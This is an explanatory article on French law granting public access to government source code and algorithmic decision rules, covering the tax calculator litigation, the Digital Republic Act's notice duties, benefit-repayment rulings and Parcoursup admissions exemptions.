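# The French right to obtain the source code of government algorithms

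## The income tax calculator: how source code became a document the public can request

In France, anyone may ask a public body for the source code of the software it uses, and the body must provide it unless a statutory exception applies. Source code is a program's instructions as its developers wrote them. The right matters because French agencies rely on software for decisions about very large numbers of people, including how much income tax each household owes and what it receives in benefits. A person who can read the code can, at least in principle, check whether it follows the law.

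The right began with a general 1978 statute on access to government documents. In 2014, an economics student invoked the statute to request the program that calculates income tax. An independent commission sided with him in 2015, and a court did so in 2016. Later that year, Parliament explicitly added source code to the documents the statute covers.

### The access law and the route to court

The Act of 17 July 1978 entitles any person to obtain the documents that public bodies hold. Since 2016 its rules have been in the *Code des relations entre le public et l'administration* (CRPA), the code on dealings between the public and the administration. Applicants need not be French or show any particular interest in the document, according to the French reply to ACA-Europe's *Communiquer ou protéger* (2016), a questionnaire for a colloquium of European administrative courts.

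The statute defines an administrative document broadly, as any document, whatever its date, form or medium, that the state, a local authority or another body with a public service task produces or receives in carrying out that task. Its examples are ordinary office papers (files, reports, minutes, circulars, correspondence), but the list is open-ended. The public can obtain a document only if it is finished, not a draft, and no exception applies. The exceptions protect interests such as the detection of offences. French lawyers call a document that meets both conditions "communicable", meaning that the body must give it to anyone who asks, even if it has never been made public.

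A public body generally has one month to answer a request, and silence counts as a refusal. To challenge a refusal, the applicant must first go to the Commission d'accès aux documents administratifs (CADA), an independent commission of eleven members drawn from the senior courts, Parliament, local government and various fields of expertise. A court will reject a claim from anyone who skipped this step, even if they apply to CADA after the case has begun. CADA gives a non-binding opinion for or against release. ACA-Europe reports that in a typical year public bodies release the documents after 80 to 85% of favourable opinions. If the public body still does not release them, the applicant can ask an administrative court to annul the refusal.

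CADA's *Rapport d'activité 2015* records 7,222 referrals that year, the most it had ever received, and an average handling time of 56 days, although the law allows one month. In the foreword, the commission's president, Marc Dandelot, complained that some agencies found it more comfortable to wait for a referral to CADA than to answer the applicant themselves.

### The student's request and CADA's opinion

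On 14 May 2014 a student at the École normale supérieure and the Paris School of Economics emailed the Direction générale des finances publiques (DGFiP), the French tax administration, to ask for the source code of the income tax simulator that it develops and runs on the ministry's website, or failing that a recent version of the code. The later judgment of the Tribunal administratif de Paris (2016), the city's administrative court, leaves out his name but records that he had a short contract in May and June 2014 with Etalab, the state's open data team. He was working on OpenFisca, a free program that simulates taxes and benefits and the effects of reforming them.

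The DGFiP gave no favourable reply, and in November 2014 the student went to CADA. The commission adopted its opinion, no. 20144578, on 8 January 2015. The French association April, which promotes free software, said in a press release, *The French Commission for Access to Administrative Documents Opens the Way* (2015), that it knew of no earlier CADA ruling on source code.

CADA (2015) took only a few lines to conclude that the source code was an administrative document. It reasoned that source code is a set of computer files containing instructions for a microprocessor, and that the DGFiP had produced these files in the course of its public service task. Anyone could therefore obtain them unless an exception applied. CADA considered one exception, which protects the search for tax offences, and found no sign that releasing the code would harm that search. This is unsurprising, since the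 program applies published tax rules to figures the taxpayer supplies. The exception is much harder to apply when a program selects people for checks, as the family benefits risk score does.

The DGFiP told CADA that the document the student wanted should be treated as one that did not exist. It argued that the application consisted of many files that would need heavy processing before anyone could use them, and that no ordinary automated process could make them comprehensible.

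The 1978 Act does not oblige a public body to create a new document, and CADA accepted that an agency need not produce a version if doing so would take more than a simple, everyday automated operation. But the student did not need a new version. CADA said that even if an agency believes re-use would be difficult or impossible, it cannot withhold the document "in the state in which" the agency holds it. The DGFiP therefore had to hand over the files as it held them, whether or not the student could use them.

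Under this rule, an agency cannot refuse a request because its code is messy, but it does not have to clean the code up for the applicant. On CADA's reasoning, it does not have to write an explanatory manual either, since that would be a new document. Applicants have to make sense of the files themselves, which took a lot of work in the case of the tax calculator.

### The judgment of 10 March 2016

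The tax administration did not respond to the opinion. The student applied to the Paris administrative court on 1 June 2015, and the ministry of finance filed its defence that October. The court heard the case on 18 February 2016 and gave judgment (no. 1508951/5-2) on 10 March.

The judges started from the Act's list of exceptions, which is exhaustive and does not include source code. They found nothing in the Act to suggest that the legislature had meant to keep programs from the public. The ministry therefore had to show either that another rule prohibited disclosure or that a program was not the kind of document the Act covers, and it argued both.

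The tax administration argued that European Union law prohibited the disclosure. The EU directives on the re-use of public sector information (2003/98/EC, amended by 2013/37/EU) have a recital stating that the term "document" does not cover computer programs. The court answered that the directives govern re-use, which is what people may do with public information once they have it, while national law governs whether they can get it at all. The recital, in the passage the court quoted, leaves national rules on access unchanged.

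The right of access covers only finished documents, and the other argument was that software is never finished because developers keep changing it. This would have excluded every program that is still maintained, including a tax calculator, which changes whenever the tax law does. The court said that such a reading would deprive people of an effective right to administrative documents. It held that although programs evolve with each update, each version of the source code is a finished administrative document, and the administration can release it in that state.

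The court gave the minister two months to hand over the code. In its first-quarter newsletter, the Tribunal administratif de Paris (2016) summarized the ruling more broadly than the case required, saying that all computer programs are among the documents people can obtain under the 1978 Act.

The student had asked for a good deal more than he got. He wanted the programs for every year from 2005 to 2015, delivery of the code to Etalab, and publication under a free licence, which would let anyone copy and modify it. The court declared all of these claims inadmissible:

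- His referral to CADA had concerned only the most recent version of the simulator. He had never put the earlier versions to the commission, so he could not bring them to court.
- The Act obliges a public body to give documents to the people who ask for them. Etalab had not asked, and neither had the general public, so the court would not order delivery to either. The claim for a free licence depended on publication and failed with it.

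The first of these points follows from treating each version as a separate document. A researcher who wants to see how a program changed over ten years should name all ten versions in both the request and the referral to CADA, to avoid having to start over. The second mattered less to the student, because CADA had already said that anyone could re-use the code, including for economic research, provided no third party held intellectual property rights in it. The DGFiP had not mentioned any such rights. Still, the judgment gave the code only to the student.

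### The release of April 2016

The administration published the source code under a free licence, although the court had declined to order either publication or such a licence. On 1 April 2016, three weeks after the judgment, De Jaeger (2016) reported in *Le Figaro* that the administration had released the code of the calculator for income tax and the wealth tax, and was inviting developers to create new services for taxpayers. Etalab put a copy on the code-hosting site GitHub under CeCILL 2.1, a French free software licence, according to the entry *calculette-impots-m-source-code* in code.gouv.fr's public catalogue of government code.

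The release came with a two-day coding event. *The French Tax Administration (DGFIP) holds a Hackathon*, a notice from IOTA, an organisation of European tax administrations, mentions eight projects. The winners found a way to cut the computing time. Another team built a tool for comparing one's tax return with those of other taxpayers. Schneider (2016), in *Alignement de représentations dans l'écosystème fiscal*, presented an interface for volunteers to match the names that different sources give to the same tax concept. These projects were prototypes, and nobody at the event seems to have set out to check the state's calculations.

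The national statistics institute and the statistics department of the social ministries followed on 14 June by opening the source code of Ines, their model of how taxes and benefits affect household living standards (LaMalice, 2016, *L'Insee et la Drees ouvrent le code source du modèle Ines*).

### What the release left out

*A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2020) gives the best account of what the published source code could and could not do. It describes Mlang, a compiler that the three computer scientists wrote to try to run the code. A compiler translates source code into a form a computer can execute.

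They needed one because the DGFiP writes its tax rules in M, a language it designed around 1990 and nobody else uses. The version for 2018 has about 92,000 lines in 48 files. Most lines are formulas that give a value to a variable, and the rest are checks that stop the calculation when a tax return makes no sense. One check, slightly simplified, adds the boxes for "single" and "married", each worth 1 if ticked, and raises an error if the sum exceeds 1.

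The M code looks readable, but the language has its own rules for blanks and rounding. A box that the taxpayer leaves blank has no value, which M treats differently from zero. Adding a blank to a number treats the blank as zero, but multiplying a number by a blank gives a blank. Programmers at the DGFiP therefore add a seemingly pointless "+ 0" in many rules to turn blanks into zeros where they need a number. To round a positive amount, M adds 0.50005 and drops the fraction, so 100.49996 becomes 101 rather than 100. Someone who applied the published formulas with ordinary arithmetic would miscalculate the tax for some households.

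The release contained no explanation of these rules, and Merigoux and colleagues took more than a year to work them out. At first they entered invented households into the DGFiP's online simulator and adjusted their understanding of M until their results matched the simulator's. This gave them some credibility with the administration. It then let them read its compiler's source code in its offices, on condition that they took nothing away.

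There they could also study a larger gap in the published rules, which do not calculate anyone's tax by themselves. In the 1990s the DGFiP began running the rules more than once for the same household, with slightly different inputs each time, to show taxpayers the effect of a reform. It wrote the instructions for these repeated runs in the programming language C and kept adding special cases. For instance, one run might leave out a category of tax credits and keep a few of the results as inputs for the next run. By 2020 this driver program had grown to 35,000 lines. The DGFiP did not publish it because it feared that somebody might use a malicious tax return to exploit a security flaw in the code. Without the driver, according to the paper, taxpayers cannot reproduce the computation.

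The public had most of the rules but lacked the program that controls the order in which they are applied and how often. The 2016 judgment had ordered the release of the simulator's "source code" without listing its parts, and people discovered how many there were only when they tried to use the ones they had. The researchers designed a small companion language, M++, and rewrote the missing program's logic in it. They could publish the result because it contained none of the C code.

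### Testing the code against the state's own results

The DGFiP has a private collection of test cases, written by hand by its lawyers, that give the correct tax for fictitious households. To check that their reconstruction matches the original, Merigoux and colleagues extracted 476 usable cases from the part of the collection they could access, and Mlang gave the official result in all of them. They then altered these cases at random to obtain 1,267 more, on which the two systems also agreed.

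The random variants stayed close to the originals, so the researchers turned to fuzzing, a technique in which a program generates inputs automatically and keeps the ones that reach new parts of the code. It produced some 30,000 valid households, which they reduced to 275. These exposed a few bugs in Mlang itself and tested parts of the tax rules that none of the DGFiP's cases had covered. Publication had thus helped an outside team find gaps in the administration's own testing, a more useful result than the coding event produced. However, the team had seen only some of the official tests, and not those for tax that the DGFiP adjusts after an audit, where special rules apply.

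Researchers could also use the working code to answer other questions. When the only inputs were marital status and the couple's salaries, the compiler could reduce the calculation from 656,020 instructions to 553, few enough for a patient person to read. In related work, *Étude formelle de l'implémentation du code des impôts* used an automated solver to infer general properties of the tax calculation, which could refine economists' estimates of how it redistributes income. OpenFisca, the state's separate reimplementation of the tax and benefit system in Python, cannot fully replace the official program for this work. Merigoux and colleagues note that it does not handle every corner case and that its results have no legal force.

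These tests all compare one program with another. According to the project's own page, MLanguage's *The Mlang compiler*, passing them means that Mlang reproduces the DGFiP's computation, but not that the computation follows the law. If the DGFiP had misread an article of the tax code, a perfect copy would repeat the mistake.

Finding such a mistake requires comparing the code with the law, which is hard even when the code is published. In *Catala*, Merigoux and Huttner (2022) reproduce a few lines of the published income tax code and ask which article they implement. They conclude that only the person who wrote the lines could tell. One article of law may turn up in ten different places in the program, and one passage of code may apply ten articles at once. Statutes also tend to state a general rule and then its exceptions, whereas a program has to test for the exceptions first. Huttner is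 a lawyer and Merigoux a computer scientist, and in their experience lawyers can follow a program's logic well enough but get lost without the numbered structure they use to navigate a statute.

More tests would not settle the matter either. The tax return has over 1,500 input variables, so the possible combinations far outnumber the households in France, and the law changes every year. Merigoux and Huttner propose instead that a lawyer and a programmer write such programs together, article by article, with each piece of code directly beneath the text it implements. They designed the programming language Catala for this. The plan is sensible for new programs, but it does little to help someone who has just obtained an old one. The income tax calculator is also fairly small. By their count, it has about 100,000 lines, while the code for social benefits has 6.9 million lines of COBOL, a business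 programming language from around 1960.

Mlang began outside the tax administration but has since moved inside it. In 2020 its developers had formal approval to begin replacing the DGFiP's old system, and by September 2022, according to MLanguage, the compiler passed all of the DGFiP's private tests for income from 2018 to 2021. The software company OCamlPro lists a production-ready version among its projects. On 30 January 2026 the maintainers closed the GitHub repository to further changes. According to code.gouv.fr's *Mlang*, the project now has a repository under the tax administration's account on a code-hosting site for public bodies, and the catalogue's dates suggest that it opened at about the time the old one closed. Mlang still has a free licence, and the DGFiP still publishes its M rules. However, almost ten years after the court ordered the release, the closed GitHub page still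 describes the instructions for the repeated runs as a reconstruction of unpublished DGFiP code.

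## The 2016 Digital Republic Act: what agencies must disclose and how the courts apply it

The Paris court ordered the release of the tax calculator under a 1978 statute that did not mention software. Seven months later, the Digital Republic Act of 7 October 2016 added source code to the examples of administrative documents in article L. 300-2 of the CRPA, so an agency can no longer argue that programs fall outside the right of access.

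The Act also gave rights to people affected by algorithmic decisions, because source code is of little use to someone like a benefit claimant and would not show whether the agency had used it in her case. When an agency bases an individual decision on an algorithm, it must say so on the decision itself, in what is called the algorithmic notice. If the person asks, the agency must also provide the rules of the processing, a plain description of how the algorithm reached its result. Larger agencies must publish such rules online for their main algorithms.

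Lanna (2026), in *France*, a survey of the law on automated decisions, counts these as four obligations. They differ in who can rely on them and in what follows from a breach:

| Duty | Who can rely on it | What the agency must provide | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code (L. 300-2) | Anyone | The program's files, as the agency holds them | CADA, then a court, which can order release |
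| Algorithmic notice (L. 311-3-1) | The person the decision concerns | A statement on the decision that the agency used an algorithm | The decision is void if a program made it alone; otherwise courts almost always reject the complaint |
| Rules of the processing (L. 311-3-1) | The same person, on request | An explanation of how the algorithm worked in that case | CADA, then a court |
| Online publication (L. 312-1-3) | Everyone, without a request | The rules of the main algorithms behind individual decisions | No specific penalty; CADA, then a court, can review a refusal to publish |

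The Senate added the notice to the government's bill in 2016, against the government's wishes, according to *L’ineffectivité du droit d’accès à l’information sur les algorithmes* (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025), a study by lawyers and computer scientists at the university in Créteil, near Paris. The government wanted to let agencies judge when to tell people about an algorithm, but the senators thought people could not use their right to ask for the rules if they did not know an algorithm was involved.

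### One decision under the four duties

A tenant might receive €250 a month in housing benefit from her local CAF. The CAF's software could then take in new figures for her income and cut the payment to €180 without any member of staff looking at the file.

The letter announcing the cut must carry the notice. The Premier ministre's *Décret no 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017), which took effect that September, requires the notice to state the purpose of the processing and remind the tenant that she can ask for its rules. The notice must also explain how to ask, and how to go to CADA if the CAF refuses.

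If she does ask, the CAF owes her four items in a form she can understand:

- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision (here, it made the decision alone);
- the data it processed and their sources, such as her rent and the income figures another body supplied;
- the parameters it applied to her situation, with any weighting, such as the income ceiling for a household of her size;
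- the operations it carried out.

With these she could redo the calculation and perhaps find that the CAF had counted a month's wages twice. If the CAF refuses or does not answer, she can go to CADA. Only the person the decision concerns has this right, so neither her neighbour nor a researcher can make the request. *Les algorithmes publics*, the government's guide for agencies on data.gouv.fr, applies the same duties to decisions about companies and associations, so that person may be an organisation.

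Anyone, including the neighbour and the researcher, can ask for the benefit program's source code. The code would contain the rules for every kind of household but none of the tenant's data. The tenant would probably learn more from the four items than from millions of lines of code. A researcher checking whether the program treats all lone parents correctly needs the code, because an explanation of one case covers only the rules used in that case.

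The tenant may also be able to read the general rules online without requesting them. According to data.gouv.fr, the duty to publish them applies to administrations with more than 50 full-time equivalent staff and to local authorities with more than 3,500 inhabitants. It covers only the "main" algorithms behind individual decisions, and the article does not define "main". An agency can comply without publishing any code.

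### The exceptions that matter for software

The interests protected by article L. 311-5, 2° include the security of public bodies' information systems. The DGFiP gave a reason of this kind for withholding part of the tax calculator. The same list contains the offence-detection exception, which now covers all offences, not only tax offences. This exception matters most for programs that select people for checks, because a claimant who knew what raised her risk score might be able to avoid it.

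The exceptions that apply to source code also limit agencies' duties to give notice, explain the rules and publish them. If disclosure would harm an interest these exceptions protect, an agency may withhold the rules and even leave the notice off the decision.

Two other exceptions protect the companies that supply software. Article L. 311-6 lets agencies disclose business secrets, including technical processes, only to the business concerned, and article L. 311-4 makes access subject to copyright. How often these exceptions matter depends on who writes the program. Lanna reports that French agencies mostly write their own programs, including those for income tax and family benefits, while the police and security services tend to buy theirs. The Ministry of the Interior used four companies for the video surveillance software at the 2024 Paris Olympics. Copyright protects how a program is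 written, not the method it applies, so it is a weaker ground for refusing to explain the rules than for refusing to release the code.

If an agency can separate the protected part of a document from the rest, it must release the rest. For example, it cannot withhold a whole program because a configuration file contains a password. Universities have a further exemption for the algorithms they use locally to select applicants.

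### Decisions that a program makes alone

The tenant's €180 letter falls under a stricter regime because no human took part in the decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, but national law may authorise them. France did so for administrative decisions in an Act of 20 June 2018. The conditions are now in article 47 of the Data Protection Act of 6 January 1978, a different statute from the access law of July 1978.

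Under article 47, the program may not use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. The agency must also keep control of the algorithm as it changes, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and in terms they can understand, how it applied the algorithm to them. *Amendement no CL237*, by the bill's rapporteur, Paula Forteza, added the requirement to explain (Forteza, 2018). The decision must carry the algorithmic notice, or it is void.

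The Senate's law committee had noticed that agencies were reluctant to give the notice, so it proposed putting the penalty in article L. 311-3-1, where it would also have covered partly automated decisions. Parliament instead adopted a government amendment that moved the penalty to the data protection statute. The government explained in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement no 10* (2018) that article L. 311-3-1 applies to partly automated decisions, but that the notice could be an essential safeguard only where the algorithm was the sole basis for the decision. Since then, partly automated decisions have required a notice, but no provision specifies what happens if the agency omits it.

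Ducros and colleagues think the government caused this confusion, "deliberately or not". The explanation in the amendment leaves little doubt that the government meant to limit automatic nullity to fully automated decisions. But it did not tell judges to ignore a missing notice in every other case.

The penalty took effect on 1 July 2020. Forteza, a deputy, then submitted a written question, *Transparence des algorithmes publics*, asking the minister for solidarity and health how CNAF was applying the notice rule. If the tenant's letter has no notice, she can have the cut annulled. But if an employee glanced at the new figure before the letter went out, the CAF can argue that a human took part, and the automatic penalty may no longer apply. In *Algorithmes, systèmes d’IA et services publics* (2024), the Défenseur des droits, the ombudsman for people's dealings with public services, therefore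 questions how substantial human involvement is in decisions that agencies call partly automated.

### The constitutional ruling on algorithms that change their own rules

Before the 2018 Act came into force, a group of senators challenged it in the Conseil constitutionnel. They argued that an agency would give up its own judgement of individual cases if it let an algorithm decide alone. They were especially concerned about programs that learn. If a program can revise the rules it applies, the agency may not know which rules produced a decision, and nobody can publish those rules in advance.

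In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, the court upheld the provisions. It reasoned that they only allow an agency to assess a person's situation through an algorithm, using rules and criteria the agency has set beforehand, and that the algorithm can apply only existing law. The court also relied on the safeguards. The agency must give the person the notice and, on request, the main features of the processing. The person must be able to appeal to the agency, which may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone, and the algorithm may not process sensitive data.

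The court therefore held that an agency may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without harming an interest protected by article L. 311-5, 2°. The same applies if the algorithm can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. An agency could still use machine learning if developers trained a model on past cases, the agency checked and approved it, and the model stayed unchanged until the next approved version. But the agency would have to explain to each person how it had applied the model to their case. The Défenseur des droits points out that even the designers of learning systems can lose the ability to understand the logic of the results.

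The limit on secret algorithms gives agencies an incentive to have an employee make the final decision, because they can then use an algorithm and keep it confidential. The employee may well protect the claimant from a mistake by the program. However, only fully automated decisions are automatically void when the required notice is missing, so the claimant loses that protection once an employee is involved.

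### Fourteen requests and very few judgments on code

The Créteil researchers tested these rights in 2023. They chose fourteen algorithms that public bodies and companies use in decisions, from opening a metro station gate to estimating the risk of tax fraud. Depending on the case, they asked for the source code, the rules of the processing or the underlying logic, which data protection law covers. They received six replies on the substance, five of which were refusals. The sixth came from Pôle emploi, the public employment service, which sent the source code of the program that decides which emails from jobseekers its staff should handle first.

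Fourteen requests are too few to estimate how often agencies comply, and the sample included private companies, which the CRPA generally does not bind. But the researchers knew which articles to cite, and in eight of the fourteen cases they still received neither what they requested nor a reasoned refusal.

They then tried to find out how disputes over source code end. They turned to CADA's opinions because every such dispute goes to CADA first, but CADA could not supply a complete set. One of the researchers, Noé Wagener, had to refer the refusal to CADA itself. In its January 2024 opinion, CADA found that it lacked both the software and the staff to anonymise its opinions properly, and it gave itself a year to release those from before October 2023. Ducros and colleagues note that it missed the deadline.

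A search of court judgments from June 2022 to August 2024 found only two relevant ones on source code. There may have been many more disputes, because some applicants get the code after a favourable opinion from CADA and others give up without going to court. With so few judgments, agencies and applicants have little guidance on how the exceptions apply to software.

### The 163 rulings on the notice

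Article L. 311-3-1 comes up in court more often. Ducros and colleagues searched the administrative courts' public database for the article number, removed irrelevant results by hand and were left with 163 rulings from the same period, about six a month. The database is incomplete, so there were probably others.

All but two of the 163 cases concerned social benefits. In most of them, a CAF or a département (the county-level authority that finances the minimum income) had demanded repayment, and the recipient asked the court to annul the demand. Claimants suspected that they had been checked because of CNAF's risk score, and complained that the letter demanding repayment had no algorithmic notice.

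In 90% of the cases, the claimant had the same lawyer, Pierre-Henry Desfarges, who had studied internet law before he specialised in benefits. He told the researchers that his interest in digital law had brought the article into these disputes, and few other lawyers seem to use it. The cases therefore don't show that French agencies use most of their algorithms for benefits. The Défenseur des droits also receives few complaints about algorithms, and explains that people contest the result of a decision rather than the algorithm because they cannot see how the agency reached it.

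Courts accepted the argument about the missing notice once. On 6 December 2022, the administrative court of Cergy-Pontoise, near Paris, annulled a demand to repay housing benefit (no. 2009989). The claimant had asserted that the CAF used an algorithmic formula, and the CAF did not deny it. The judges held that an inspector's investigation does not rule out the use of an algorithm as well to calculate what a claimant is owed or must repay, so the CAF should have included the notice. The next day, the same court rejected the same argument in another case because an inspector had investigated. The first claimant therefore seems to have won largely because the CAF did not contest that it had used an algorithm.

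Claimants almost never took the question further. They cannot appeal against these judgments and have to go directly to the Conseil d'État, where legal aid is hard to get. Ducros and colleagues also suspect that repeated defeats discouraged people. Another reason may be that claimants won on other grounds in about two in five of the cases they list, and so had no need to pursue the argument about the notice.

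### Selecting a file and deciding a case

Suppose that a year later the tenant's risk score leads the CAF to check her file. An inspector visits, concludes that she has not declared a partner's wages, and the CAF demands €900. Under the reasoning in most of the 163 rulings, this demand needs no notice, because article L. 311-3-1 requires one only for a decision taken "on the basis of" algorithmic processing. The algorithm led to the check, but the CAF based its demand on the inspector's findings.

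Ducros and colleagues object that the judges are treating a single process as two, because the demand depended on the check, which would not have happened without the score.

There is a good case for the courts' reading, though. The undeclared wages justify the demand, and the tenant would owe the same €900 if the CAF had drawn her name at random. She can challenge the inspector's findings without knowing anything about her score. If every decision with an algorithm somewhere in its history had to carry a notice, the notice would appear on so many letters that it would tell people less. The weakness of this reading is that it addresses only whether the debt is correct. If the score leads the CAF to inspect lone parents far more often than other households with similar errors, the selection is unfair even if each repayment demand is correct, and a court reviewing one debt at a time will not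 detect the unfairness.

The courts' reading is also less convincing when software does more than select the file. After the inspector's visit, a program may well recalculate the tenant's benefit to produce the €900 figure. The Cergy-Pontoise judges allowed for that possibility, but many of the other rulings find that there was no relevant algorithm simply because an inspector was involved. Five rulings, including one by the Conseil d'État, state that the article applies when an algorithm is the basis of a decision "in whole or in part". Eight others reject the complaint because the algorithm was not the *sole* basis. That test is hard to defend, since the government itself acknowledged in 2018 that the article is not limited to such cases. The Défenseur des droits also applies the CRPA duties whenever an algorithm helps an agency to decide.

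Claimants face other obstacles. In five rulings, the judges faulted them for failing to prove that the agency had used an algorithm, which the notice should have disclosed. Although administrative courts normally ask for evidence from the only party that can have it, they did not do so here. In some minimum income cases, the claimant must first appeal to the head of the département, whose reply replaces the original decision. If the head does not reply, the judges treat the silence as a decision made without an algorithm, and defects in the earlier letter no longer count.

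In 37 rulings the judges added that the article only entitles people to information on request, which implies that a missing notice cannot make a decision unlawful. French courts annul a decision for a formal defect only if the defect is substantial. Ducros and colleagues argue that a missing notice can be a substantial defect, because someone who does not know about the algorithm cannot ask for its rules and so cannot learn the reasons for the decision. One difficulty with this argument, which they concede, is that an agency that must give reasons has to do so without waiting for a request. Another is that the article is among the CRPA's rules on access to documents.

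They suggest that claimants might do better to challenge the selection itself. The EU's Court of Justice took a comparable approach in the 2023 SCHUFA case, when it treated a credit score as a decision in its own right. To try this in France, the tenant would first have to find out that she was selected on the basis of a score, and as the courts currently read the law, the letter demanding €900 does not have to include that information.

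## University admissions: how Parliament limited access to local selection algorithms

French universities are exempt from most of the disclosure duties of the 2016 Act when they use algorithms to rank applicants. Parliament created the exemption in March 2018, in the same law that set up a new national admissions platform. The old platform had already led to a dispute over source code.

### The source code of APB

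From 2011 the ministry ran first-year admissions through a platform called Admission post-bac (APB). Selective courses chose their own students. Other courses are in principle open to anyone with the baccalauréat, the school-leaving diploma, and when one of them had too many applicants, a national algorithm ranked them. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire, Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020), the court's notes on its later admissions ruling, lists the criteria in order of importance: the applicant's education district, where they had ranked the course on their list, and their family situation. A random number broke any remaining ties.

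In March 2016 the association Droits des lycéens, which defends the rights of secondary school pupils, asked the education ministry what criteria APB used and on what legal basis. CADA gave an opinion in the association's favour that June. In October the ministry handed over the source code of one algorithm, which assigned students to oversubscribed courses. The code came on paper, without explanatory comments. In a written question to the Assemblée nationale, a deputy described a printout in a stamped envelope and asked whether the government planned to adopt a more modern method. To run the program, the association would have had to scan the pages or retype them.

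Although the format was poor, the association had asked for the right program, because APB itself did the ranking. This also made APB legally vulnerable. In August 2017 the data protection authority, CNIL, gave the ministry formal notice to remedy several breaches, including fully automating these decisions and failing to give applicants who contested the result information about the algorithm.

### The two layers of Parcoursup

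The Act of 8 March 2018 replaced APB with Parcoursup. The new system had 980,000 candidates in 2025, according to *Mission flash sur Parcoursup* (Courbon and Gumbs, 2026), a report by two members of the Assemblée nationale. Ranking is now local, with a panel of teachers examining the applications for each course and putting the candidates in order. Selective courses can also reject applicants. The national program then sends offers in that order and passes on any place a candidate turns down. It also moves some candidates up the list, for instance to meet a quota for scholarship holders.

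The ministry published the source code of this national algorithm on 21 May 2018. Parliament had gone further than the general access law by requiring the ministry to release the algorithm and a summary of the specification along with the code.

The ministry offers the panels a spreadsheet in which each row is a candidate. Some columns hold school grades, which the panel weights, and others hold the assessment by the candidate's teachers. The panel must also enter its own mark for the file. It can change marks by hand if it leaves a short comment. Panels may use other software or none at all.

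Suppose Alice and Bruno are competing for the last place on a course, and the panel looks only at two grades out of 20:

| | Maths | French | Average with equal weights | Average with maths counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 16 | 10 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Bruno | 11 | 16 | 13.5 | 12.7 |

Suppose Alice and Bruno are competing for one university place. If the admissions panel weights all subjects equally, Bruno gets it, but if maths counts twice, Alice does. The national program receives the panel's ranking and runs the same instructions either way, so Bruno could read all of its source code without learning why he lost. If Alice had a scholarship, the code would show how a quota might have put her ahead of him, but the weights are in the panel's spreadsheet. Jacques Grosperrin, who reported on the bill for the Senate, pointed this out in January 2018, before the ministry had published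 anything.

Parts of the national system also remain unpublished. Latombe's written question to the minister, *Vulnérabilités et manque de transparence de Parcoursup*, reports that CADA favoured giving the association Ouvre-boîte the code of the whole application, except the fragments describing its security measures. The *8e rapport annuel au Parlement* (2026) of the Comité éthique et scientifique de Parcoursup et Mon Master states that the rules for ordering course search results are unpublished as well. This independent committee, which the 2018 Act created to oversee admissions, had already recommended publishing them.

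### The exemption for local criteria

Under article L. 612-3 of the education code, a university does not have to give the algorithmic notice, explain the rules of the processing or publish them online. It only has to tell candidates that they can ask for the criteria and methods the panel used to examine their application, and for the educational reasons behind the decision. The stated purpose is to protect the secrecy of the panels' deliberations.

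The government had proposed the exemption by amendment. It relied on a February 2016 Conseil d'État ruling that the access law does not give access to documents that examination juries prepare for their deliberations. It argued that candidates could still understand the decision in their own case.

Senator Stéphane Piednoir complained that Parliament was replacing an algorithm that was at least national with rather opaque local ones. The minister, Frédérique Vidal, answered that the law already provided for the publication of algorithms, but did not make clear whether she meant the national one or the local ones. She also persuaded Grosperrin to withdraw an amendment requiring disclosure of the local algorithms by saying that the government's text already did what he wanted. A few weeks later, the Senate used the data protection bill to delete the exemption, but the Assemblée nationale restored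 it at the government's request.

### UNEF's requests and the two rulings of 2019

The student union UNEF began asking universities for their local algorithms in July 2018, according to its press release (UNEF, 2019). The Université des Antilles, in the French Caribbean, did not answer. CADA thought the new law ruled out access for third parties such as a union. It said it regretted this and encouraged universities to publish their algorithms voluntarily.

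The administrative court in Guadeloupe (Tribunal administratif de la Guadeloupe) disagreed in its judgment of 4 February 2019, *N° 1801094*. It noted that the exemption mentions only two articles of the CRPA, those on explaining and on publishing the rules, and does not mention article L. 311-1, the general right to request documents. UNEF was not a candidate and had not asked for online publication, so the general right still applied to it.

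The university also argued that disclosure would breach the secrecy of deliberations. The court replied that UNEF would learn which criteria the panels had used and how they had weighted and ranked them, but nothing about what a panel thought of any candidate. It gave the university one month to hand over the algorithms and their source code, with a penalty of €100 for each day of delay. The copy had to be on the same medium the university used, or a compatible one, which should have ruled out another paper printout.

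The judgment followed the wording of the exemption closely. Oddly, though, this meant that a union could obtain the full algorithm, while the candidates whom the algorithm had helped to rank could obtain only an explanation.

On 12 June 2019 the Conseil d'État reversed the lower court's decision (no. 427916). It accepted that the CRPA would normally give access to these algorithms and their source code. But it concluded from the parliamentary debates that the legislature had meant the exemption to replace the general right of access as well. Only candidates could obtain information, and only about the criteria and methods applied to their own application. The university could still choose to publish its algorithms.

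### The constitutional decision of 3 April 2020

UNEF had made the same request to the universities of La Réunion and Corsica. When it lost those cases too, it used its appeals to challenge the exemption itself, through a procedure that lets a party to a case contest a statute already in force. The Conseil d'État referred the question to the Conseil constitutionnel in January 2020.

The union relied on article 15 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which allows society to hold public officials to account. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Decision no. 2020-834 QPC of 3 April 2020* (2020) derives a constitutional right of access to administrative documents from this article. Until then the court had recognised such a right only for public archives. Parliament may limit access for a constitutional reason or in the general interest, provided the limit is not disproportionate to its aim.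 The court could therefore test the admissions exemption against a standard that Parliament cannot change by ordinary statute.

The exemption passed most of the test. The court accepted that secrecy protects the independence of the panels and the authority of their decisions. It considered the restriction proportionate partly because no university may decide on an application by algorithm alone. The panel, and then the head of the institution, must assess the application's merits. Under the court's 2018 ruling on fully automated decisions, a university can also keep its algorithm confidential partly because of this human assessment.

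The court also considered what candidates learn before they apply, such as the general criteria for each course, and what they can request after a rejection. But other people had no way to find out which criteria the panels had actually used, even after admissions were over. The court found this disproportionate. It upheld the exemption on condition that each institution publishes, after the national round, the criteria it used to examine applications and the extent to which it used algorithms. A report is enough, and it must respect candidates' privacy.

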